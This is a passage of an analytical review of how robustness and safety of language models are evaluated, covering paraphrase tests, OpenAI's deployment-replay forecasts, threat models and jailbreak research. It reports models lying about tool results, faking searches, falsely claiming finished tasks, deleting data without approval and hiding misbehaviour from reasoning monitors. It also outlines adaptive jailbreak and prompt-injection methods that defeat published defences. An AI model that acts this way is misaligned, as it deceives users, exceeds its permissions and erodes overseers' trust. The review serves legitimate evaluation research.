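The strict reading also covers combinations of edits, since two edits that each preserve the right answer preserve it together. When the team applied pairs of edits to Qwen 3 8B, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by up to about 45%, far more than under any single edit. The order of the edits also affected accuracy.

A single change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any swap, even between two models with nearly equal scores, so it is less dramatic than it sounds. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking most, and extra spaces around punctuation changed it least.

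### Same answer, different difficulty

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared two kinds of rewriting on 23 models. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other changed the sentence structure but kept the words. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points, and changes in sentence structure lowered them by 1.6. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 under synonyms (1 would mean an identical order). This may be because the models ranged from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, so many of their scores were far apart. Rankings were less stable on a reading test and a clinical one.

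The loss under synonyms seems to conflict with *Brittlebench*, where new words lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by only 0.8 points on average over six tests. In the study by Kostić and colleagues, the same model loses 9.3 points on MMLU. The tests differ in part, but an example from the Kostić study suggests a further reason. The correct option in a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", which the rewriting turns into "Ladder of necessities". The right option is still D, but the original phrase is the standard name of Maslow's theory, so the question now tests both whether someone knows the name and whether they can recognise it from a synonym.

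A defender could reply that an expert would still choose D, which is probably true. On this view, a model should do as well as a competent reader on every version, even if some versions are harder. But because some versions may be harder, a loss of accuracy can't by itself show that models rely on surface wording, which is what Kostić and colleagues conclude from their results.

Rewriting can also make questions easier. In *Brittlebench*, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 1.8 and 3.2 points higher under all three kinds of paraphrase. *Brittlebench* suggests that models may be robust to paraphrase, or that a language model may standardise a question when rewriting it, which makes it easier for other models to handle. GPT-5's loss of 5.7 points is evidence against a general advantage, but the interval is wide, from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

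Until someone separates these explanations, a small loss under machine-written paraphrases is weak evidence that a model will perform well across the variety of human writing. The obvious remedy is to test with human-written paraphrases. *State of What Art?* used an existing set of them for 14 tasks and found strong agreement between rankings on only three, so the instability it reports isn't caused only by machine rewriting.

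### Distance as a substitute for meaning

Checking the right answer after every edit takes work, and some researchers use a measure of distance instead. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines the admissible changes to a prompt x as all texts x′ within a budget ε:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε

The simplest distances count edits, such as words or word fragments inserted, deleted or replaced. These counts can overstate or understate how much the task has changed. A faithful paraphrase may replace almost every word, while swapping "max" for "min" replaces one word and reverses the task.

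Maloyan therefore adds a semantic distance. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Texts whose lists point in nearly the same direction have a distance close to zero.

The result depends on the embedding model, especially in specialised fields, so Maloyan asks researchers to keep to one embedding model or test what happens with another. *Brittlebench* uses a different embedding model from Maloyan's, so we can't tell from its similarity scores whether its edits would fit Maloyan's usual budget for paraphrasing, a distance of 0.05 to 0.2. Leaving out the paraphrases, its edited questions have an average cosine similarity of 0.962 to the originals, which is a distance of 0.038.

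Golsefid measures the strength of most changes by the share of characters that differ, because anyone can reproduce that figure exactly. She checks meaning separately with a language model.

A better embedding model would not remove the basic difficulty. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, but their argument applies to any kind of input. They call a distance measure aligned with the right answers if, for every input x, all inputs with the same right answer as x are closer to it than any input with a different one. They prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the task, because anyone who had one, along with one labelled example of each class, could classify every new input correctly by finding the nearest example.

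In practice, then, the distance between two prompts will not match whether the right answer stays the same. A small limit on distance leaves out many harmless changes, while a large one includes changes that alter the right answer. A model can pass the test on those changes only by keeping its original answer, even though it is now wrong.

### Models that change too little

Tramèr and colleagues showed that models built to be robust do ignore changes that alter the right answer. They altered images of handwritten digits until people read a different digit, while keeping the changes within the limit that the models were meant to withstand. In one image, 20 changed pixels turn a 3 into a 5. One of the models came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, no change within this limit could move it from the correct answer. On images that the team altered by hand, this model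 agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it kept the old answer after the right one had changed.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) makes the same distinction for text. It calls a model "fickle" if it changes its answer when it shouldn't and "obstinate" if it keeps its answer when it should change it, for example after a negation, and proposes training against both faults.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for obstinacy in six language models from 2025. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, and reversed each task by changing a single word, such as "max" to "min". Then they ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problems. They counted a program as adapting to the new task if it failed those tests, and only 54% did.

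The true rate of adaptation may be lower, since some programs fail simply because they are faulty. The models failed about 8–15% of the problems even before any edit. When the researchers also replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral one, the median share of programs that still passed the original tests fell from 46% to 34%. This suggests that a familiar name can lead a model to reproduce a familiar solution. A tester who measured only stability would have counted all those unchanged solutions as successes.

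Defenders can answer that this objection applies to one-sided tests rather than to the view itself. On this view, the right answer determines both when a model's answer should stay the same and when it should change. Ismailov and Asanova themselves recommend measuring both.

Golsefid's framework already does this. Alongside six families of changes that preserve the answer, it has one that makes each problem unanswerable, so the right response is to say so. The four models reliably noticed when essential information was missing, but they tended to compute an answer anyway when a problem rested on an impossible premise. The two-sided version of the view meets the objection, but it requires knowing the right response to every edited prompt.

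### Questions without an agreed answer

Many questions in alignment research, such as how blunt a model's advice should be or which side of a family quarrel deserves support, have no agreed right answer. A defender can say that the view only requires two equivalent prompts to receive the same answer, whatever the right one is.

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) applies this idea to law. It tested 15 models on 138 scenarios, with nine phrasings of each question. The questions asked for judgments about ordinary meaning, which courts use to interpret legal texts. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both possible judgments at least once. A single differing judgment is enough to count, so the figure doesn't show how evenly the judgments split. But a lawyer who planned to rely on such a model would have reason to worry, even without knowing which judgment was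 correct.

Sameness is harder to define for longer replies. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of short cases and added five kinds of noise to the text. The number of features often changed, but the lists' similarity in meaning stayed above a preset minimum for every model and every kind of noise. The paper treats high similarity as harder to interpret than low similarity, and a model that always produced the same vague list would score well. Measuring similarity also raises the problem of choosing a distance again, this time between replies.

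On questions of value, two different answers may both be acceptable, so a model can switch between them without being wrong. Researchers also disagree about whether rewording some scenarios changes the question.

Even a mathematics problem can lack an agreed right response once the prompt contains instructions. Golsefid counts adding conflicting instructions as a change that preserves the answer. Her tests add, for example, a line that hints at the wrong operation or one that claims an administrator's authority to override the task. The problem's solution stays the same, but a user who adds such a line may want the model to follow it. The right response then depends on whose instructions the model should obey.

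## The view that real use decides

One way to weigh prompt changes is by how often they occur. Llama 3.1 8B loses a lot of accuracy when quotation marks are added to a question. This is a serious fault if a company's software adds them to every question, but it matters little if hardly anyone types them.

On the view that real use decides, a test result supports a claim about behaviour in the world only if the test uses prompts that people actually send, in their real proportions. Let w(x) be the share of real prompts that are x, and p(x) the chance that the model misbehaves on x. The rate of misbehaviour in use is then:

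rate = sum over all prompts x of w(x) × p(x)

The shares w(x) make up the deployment distribution. A test on invented or deliberately hard prompts uses different shares, and nobody can calculate the failure rate in real use from the test result alone. In the hypothetical example of rewordings and personas, a tester who knew only the 7% failure rate from the equal mix could not work out the 2.1% rate in real use.

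Holders of this view don't need to edit prompts, because users already supply the paraphrases, typos and personas. They measure how often a model fails across that variety, but this overall rate doesn't show which wording caused a failure.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before a release, nobody has the prompts that users will send to the new model. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, uses conversations with the previous model instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

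1. The team draws a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent traffic. For each one it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team hasn't listed yet.
4. The team adds any important new kinds to its list and freezes the instructions for the judge model that will detect each kind. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
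5. After the release, the team runs the same judge on the new model's real traffic and compares the rates.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip, corrected a date, and then asked it to check train times. The replay keeps all three messages and GPT-5.2's first two replies, and GPT-5.4 writes a new reply to the third message. In preliminary experiments, simulating more than this one turn did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

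Freezing the judge's instructions keeps the comparison fair. Otherwise the team could bring the two figures closer together by changing a definition, such as that of harassment, after seeing the real rate.

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, using the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The team scored forecasts for the last three models, working retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are types of unsafe content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

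### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. They could make the comparison for nine kinds of unsafe content. Over the three releases, the rate of a given kind rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays gave the right direction in 12 of those cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

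Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. The measured failure rate on the extremism prompts was 0.0% for every model, so they predicted no change, which the team counted as a miss. Without extremism, the replays were right on nine of the ten remaining changes and the hard prompts on seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the hard prompts got the direction right nine times and the replays eight, though many of those changes may be noise.

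The replays also yield rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The table shows seven of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
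|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row was impressive, coming within 5% of the new rate even though lying about tools had tripled. The worst forecast, in the last row, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas repeating GPT-5.2's rate would have been too low by a factor of about three.

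Repeating the old rates is harder to beat than it may seem. The team had predicted that its forecasts would beat this method, but the results did not support this. The forecasts scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05).

Williams and colleagues explain this partly by the many rates that barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays were closer than the rival method on eight. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change. Selecting those behaviours afterwards also puts the rival method at a disadvantage, because it is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 on every one of them.

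The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale over all three releases. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that roughly separates common behaviours from rare ones will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replays and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

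The timing of the forecasts also limits what they show. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the replays more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published rates come from the second set. Only the first set was available when OpenAI decided on the release, and it did not score significantly better than either the old rates or the hard prompts.

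The second set scored better than the hard prompts overall, and on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't call this result confirmatory, because by then they had seen the outcomes and corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates.

The evidence therefore favours replays over hard prompts for predicting the direction of large changes in ordinary misbehaviour. It doesn't yet show that replays predict rates better than the previous model's record does.

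### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live product, or because users send the new model different prompts. To separate these causes, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own traffic. If the replay were perfect, this would reproduce GPT-5.4's actual rates, apart from random variation.

Write r(A→B) for the rate when model A answers prefixes from model B's traffic, and r(A) for A's actual rate in use. Then:

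r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the full error of the forecast. The first factor on the right reflects the change in prompts, because the model and the replay setting stay the same. The second factor reflects the replay setting, because the prompts come from the same traffic. The two can partly or fully cancel. For example, if the change in prompts doubles the estimate and the replay setting halves it, the forecast is exactly right.

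The largest errors came mostly from the replay setting. With a perfect replay, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they have since fixed.

Tool calls are harder to reproduce in a replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and those files have usually changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. This second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services.

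The team tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model received a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

Results for newer models are a little less convincing. Simulated continuations won 42% of these comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Fooling a judge model is only indirect evidence that the rates are right. The GPT-5.6 system card provides more direct evidence. It reports that replays showed more serious overreach by Sol than by GPT-5.5, such as deleting data without approval. Monitoring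 of Sol's real use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the results with the models' actual rates in ChatGPT.

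The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private traffic. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour, and was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for a free dataset two to three years out of date, although someone choosing between two models would want higher accuracy.

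Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Estimates this loose can separate common behaviours from rare ones, but they can't show whether a model meets a tight limit on failures.

WildChat did worst on six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other behaviours. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six, so they must have calculated the two figures differently. They also found a significant gap when they used a score designed for rare events, which makes the weakness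 more credible than its exact size.

A likely reason is that the sampled WildChat conversations contain little of the long work with tools in which an agent might misreport what it has done. About two thirds of them have no more than two user messages, and 3% are just a single greeting. The comparison also used ChatGPT traffic as the standard, so it doesn't show how well WildChat would predict the behaviour of a dedicated coding agent.

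Outside researchers also cannot see the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's judge model uses to detect deception. Hiding this reasoning from the judge raised Sheahan and Carroll's average error on misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

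Unlike private logs, WildChat lets researchers test models from several companies on the same conversations, as Sheahan and Carroll did with 15 models. It may still suit OpenAI's models best, since the conversations were originally with earlier versions of ChatGPT.

### Whose prompts are missing

Critics of the view can object that the sample covers only the part of real use that OpenAI could analyse. The ChatGPT replays include only users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They leave out Temporary Chats, employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, conversations with attached files, and all traffic through the API, the interface other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

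The gap affects which kinds of conversation are sampled, as well as how many. API customers write their own system prompts, so their conversations are more likely to include fixed personas, unusual templates or software that puts every question in quotation marks. People who turn off data sharing or open a Temporary Chat may have more sensitive things to discuss. A low failure rate among the remaining conversations is weak evidence about either group.

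Williams and colleagues reply by limiting their claim to say that their estimates are most representative of this filtered traffic. The method could work on other traffic that a company has the right to use, as the Codex study shows. Another company's product would still need its own sample, because its system prompt and customers differ from ChatGPT's.

A second objection is that future use will differ from past use. People may give a more capable model harder tasks, and they change what they ask once they learn what it can do. The evidence is fairly reassuring for small steps between models, since the change in prompts between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accounted for a factor of about 2.5 at most. Using the most recent conversations may reduce the error further. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although updates to the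 system prompt may explain some of that variation.

Williams and colleagues don't extend this reassurance to a model that gains a major new ability. When a product first lets a model send email or spend money, the old conversations contain no requests to do either, so replaying them can't test how the model handles such requests, however large the sample.

### Rare disasters

Sampling real use is a poor way to find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The sample would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including it. Yet a product with 100 million conversations a day would produce this failure about ten times a day, which would be far too often if the failure were detailed help with a weapon.

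The audit must also detect new kinds of misbehaviour when they appear in the conversations it covers. For GPT-5.4, the team concluded that no new kind affected more than about one reply in 35,000. This assumes that the audit detects any new kind that appears at least ten times in roughly 700,000 conversations. The evidence for this assumption is a single retrospective success, in which the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. That was a fairly easy test because calculator hacking was relatively common.

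OpenAI accepts this objection. It says its experiments could detect failures only down to about one case in 200,000 messages, and it calls the method a complement to adversarial testing, not a replacement. Williams and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. If one conversation in a hundred concerns computer security, a tester could sample those conversations 50 times as densely as the rest and count each failure among them as one fiftieth of a failure. This still estimates how often failures occur in real use and makes better use of the sample, but it can't reveal a failure that no past conversation would provoke.

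People can also disagree about how much each failure should count, and more conversation logs wouldn't settle that. The formula for the rate counts every failure equally, so a mildly hostile joke weighs as much as help with a murder. A defender of this view can weight each failure by its harm and still use real frequencies, but someone then has to decide how many hostile jokes are as harmful as help with one murder.

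### Who holds the evidence

In the studies of Deployment Simulation, OpenAI supplied the conversations, the models, the judge and the published results. A forecast published before release can at least be publicly shown to be wrong, which is not true of most safety tests. Williams and colleagues also reported results unfavorable to their method, and one of their corrections to the old rates made the method look worse. But only OpenAI has the new traffic, so no one else can carry out the fifth step.

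The later record on that step is mixed. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate how often the new model would produce disallowed content. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 estimates of misaligned behaviour because the replay software had changed too much since, and it promised to prioritise such checks in future. The changes may well have improved the forecasts, but if each release brings new software and no check of the old forecast, the public never learns how accurate the forecasts are.

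The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation of internal coding work but no forecast for ChatGPT. In 54,218 tasks from employees, the judge flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be due to chance alone. However, the judge relied on the models' written reasoning, and the card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. Astra's lower count could therefore partly reflect misbehaviour that the judge missed. Readers of the card can't investigate this, but an outside group with access to the replies and tool records could.

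### Declaring the conditions of use in advance

A developer can also define real use in advance. Engineers of automated driving do this with an operational design domain, a term defined in the SAE International engineering standard J3016. The domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain types of road, weather and times of day. A claim that the system drives safely then covers only those conditions. In highly automated cars, the system itself must bring the car to a safe state if the car leaves the domain.

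For prompts, such a declaration might cover a shop's customer service assistant. The domain could be conversations in English or Spanish about orders and returns, under one fixed system prompt, with no attached files and at most 20 messages. Testers would sample or write prompts within those limits. If a conversation went outside them, the software would pass it to a staff member.

Declaring a domain would ease two of the difficulties with past traffic. A new product could have a declared domain before it had any users, and an outsider could check a test against the declaration without seeing private conversations. It isn't clear whether any developer has published a full declaration of this kind for prompts. Williams and colleagues make a more limited statement about OpenAI's forecasts, telling readers to treat them as conditional on the traffic sampled. This limits what the forecasts cover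 without limiting the product, so ChatGPT users can still attach files even though the forecasts leave those conversations out.

A declared domain fixes which prompts count but not how often each occurs. To report an average, a developer still needs real frequencies or a guess at them. To avoid guessing, the developer has to make a claim that covers every prompt in the domain. The developer also chooses the domain, and could make it so narrow that the claim is true but of little use to customers.

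Prompts are also harder to restrict than roads. Software can easily enforce a limit on length or file type, but it can't reliably distinguish a nurse's question about medicine doses from one asked by someone who intends harm. A robustness claim limited to users who are honest about their purpose would not cover the second person, who could still use the product.

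## The view that the attacker decides

Someone who pretends to be a nurse has no reason to keep to the prompts that a developer declared or that earlier users sent. If one wording fails, they can try another, including wordings that no honest user would type. People who work in computer security therefore count as admissible every change that produces a prompt a specified attacker could send, however rare.

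A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend. Cryptographers use threat models to make exact claims: a system is secure if no attacker within a given limit on computing power can break it, and this includes attackers whose methods nobody has thought of yet. Let A be the set of attackers that the threat model allows, and s(a) the chance that attacker a succeeds. The claim is then:

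for every a in A: s(a) ≤ α

This view applies Freiesleben and Grote's worst-case standard to attackers instead of prompt changes. How often a prompt occurs doesn't matter, because an attacker who needs a one-in-ten-million prompt will search for it.

### What an attacker may change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that machine learning researchers had neglected threat models. They discussed adversarial examples, mostly in image recognition. These are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. The paper distinguishes five sets of options that an attacker might have.

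| Set | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can see the difference | A photo with invisible pixel changes |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to avoid a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that fools a face scanner while guards watch |
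| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | A spam email, which must still deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that recognises faces |

Most defence papers of the time gave the attacker a randomly chosen image and let them change its pixel values only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty such papers and called their subject "abstract, toy games". They looked for a real system where an attacker would need the change to be invisible and found none. These papers often used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but that attacker could knock the sign over instead.

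They also tried larger changes on a handwritten-digit classifier with the best available defence, which had survived many attacks limited to small changes. When they altered only the background pixels and left the digit readable, the classifier got every image wrong. Drawing a random line across the image also caused an error, typically after six tries.

One member of the team, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed on a point that bears on the previous view. He thought that tests should imitate real conditions, including how often attackers turn up. If q is the share of inputs that come from attackers, then:

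error in use = (1 − q) × error on ordinary inputs + q × error under attack

One defended image classifier did slightly worse on ordinary images, so the defence was worthwhile only if q was at least 7.1%. This calculation treats attacks as part of the deployment distribution. But q is unlikely to stay fixed, because an attack that works attracts more users.

### Where prompts fit

A chatbot user who wants forbidden instructions is closest to the content-constrained attacker. The prompt has to convey what the user wants, but the user writes the whole message and usually no person reads it before the model responds, so it needn't look natural. If the user would accept any misbehaviour, such as a rude reply to post online, the input is unconstrained.

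Prompt injection means planting text in a document that the model will read. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say that a jailbreak works against the intentions of the model's developer, while an injection works against those of its user. Someone who plants text controls only part of the prompt and may not know what the user will ask. If a person might also read the document, the planted text has to be non-suspicious. If only software reads it, the attacker can plant any text.

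Neither attacker fits the content-preserving set, because neither is given a request to start from. Many safety tests take a fixed list of harmful requests and vary only how they are presented, so these tests miss an attacker who asks for something else that serves the same purpose.

### A cap on how strange a prompt may look

An unconstrained attacker is hard to test against, so some researchers look for a principled limit. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose a limit on how far a prompt may depart from natural text. They measure this with an N-gram model, which is a table of how often short runs of tokens (words or word fragments) occur. Theirs uses pairs, counted in a collection of about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. The chance that token b follows token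 a is:

P(b | a) = (times b follows a) / (times a occurs)

They add one to each count, so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a chance of zero. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is:

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

A high perplexity means that the window is full of rare pairs. The team set the cap at 38,276, the value that let through 99.9% of the natural text it had held back from the counting. This cap is generous enough to allow an extremely rare pair. Suppose six pairs in a window each have a chance of one in a thousand and the seventh has a chance of one in a billion. The perplexity is about 7,200, so the text passes. If a second pair also has a chance of one in a billion, the perplexity is about 52,000 and the text fails.

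The threat model also allows only one message, sent under a protective system prompt. Boreiko and colleagues count the attacker's total arithmetic operations so that they can compare methods under the same computing limit.

They tested five published attack methods on ten open-weight models with 300 harmful requests. Two of the methods search for strings of tokens that work, often producing gibberish, and the other three aim for readable text. Without a cap, the search methods succeeded on average 89% and 28% of the time, and the readable ones 10% to 22%. When the team applied the cap without changing the methods, success rates fell to almost zero for the search methods and only slightly for the readable ones. The team then adapted every method to stay under the cap, and the search methods again did better, succeeding 82% and 24% of the time against 10% to 19% for the readable ones. Testing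 only the unadapted methods would have made readable prompts look like the main danger.

A defender could still reject the limit. It constrains attackers only if the company runs the filter, and the filter works poorly in some languages. It blocked 0.3% of the test requests in English but 68.7% of the same requests in Finnish, 60.3% in Hungarian and 51.7% in Czech. A company with Finnish customers could hardly use it, and without the filter an attacker can send gibberish again.

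Tightening the cap gives more protection but rejects more natural text. When Boreiko and colleagues let only 95% of natural text through, the best attack struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2-7B, down from about 62%.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

The recovery of the search methods illustrates a general problem with fixed prompt sets. Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out that it matters who moves first, because a defender who moves second can collect the attacks and train a model to resist them. A fixed set of jailbreaks always puts the attacker first, whereas a real attacker can study the finished product before attacking.

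Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. The automated attacks repeatedly tried a prompt, measured how close it came to succeeding, and used the result to choose the next. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

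The contrast was sharpest when both kinds of attack ran on the same benchmark. Two defences that add or rearrange instructions in the prompt let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A defence that gives the model extra training let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Of four separate detectors, which screen text for signs of an attack, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

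Knowledge of the defence helped but wasn't always necessary. One defence relies on a hidden check. The automated attack beat it 76% of the time when given no information about the check, and 95% of the time when given full details of it.

The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they faced. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants in all of them. The participants' figure counts a scenario as a success if at least one person broke it, so it rises with the number of people trying.

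These results are strong evidence against trusting a low score on a fixed set, but weaker evidence about how easily an outsider could break a particular product. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, assumed ample computing power, and gave the attacker the detectors' confidence scores, which a company need not reveal. They also warn against comparing success rates between defences, because the benchmarks differed.

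Researchers still use fixed sets in 2026, though some now state what the results cover. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defence that rewrites prompts before the model sees them, distinguishes attackers who don't know a defence exists, those who know it exists, and those who know its exact rule and can adapt to it. It tests only the first kind and makes no claim of robustness against the third. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) limits its attacker to a single text prompt, with no access to the model's internals and no chance to adapt over several turns. A company that quoted the scores from either paper without these limits would be claiming too much.

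### Grading a break

Because testers keep breaking systems, laboratories have started to grade jailbreaks. Their main concern is the universal jailbreak. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes it as a recipe that reliably yields accurate help with a harmful process over many exchanges, rather than a single toxic reply.

In June 2026 the lack of an agreed scale became a serious problem for Anthropic. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and the US government imposed export controls on it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Access returned at the start of July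 (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that if regulators recalled any company's model over one narrow jailbreak, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock requests it blocks only as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones and from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

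With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic then drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that concern computer security. It adds up scores on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: how many different harmful tasks does it work on?
- Ease of weaponization: how little work and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
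- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of it?

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores are.

This makes severity depend on the rest of the world as well as on the model. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before that would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, a developer's record can improve when a competitor releases a model with weaker safeguards.

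Measuring against available tools makes sense if the aim is to estimate added harm. It also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, and the company published the draft after that dispute. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) see the public scale as an improvement on current practice, in which developers often grade reports by unpublished rules that differ between companies. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of the score on how many companies and models a jailbreak affects, which Anthropic's four questions don't cover.

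### Can effort replace a list of prompts?

Another kind of claim states how much work it takes to break a model, without listing prompts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, this time rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government describes the increase as going from minutes to several hours. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have shown no progress.

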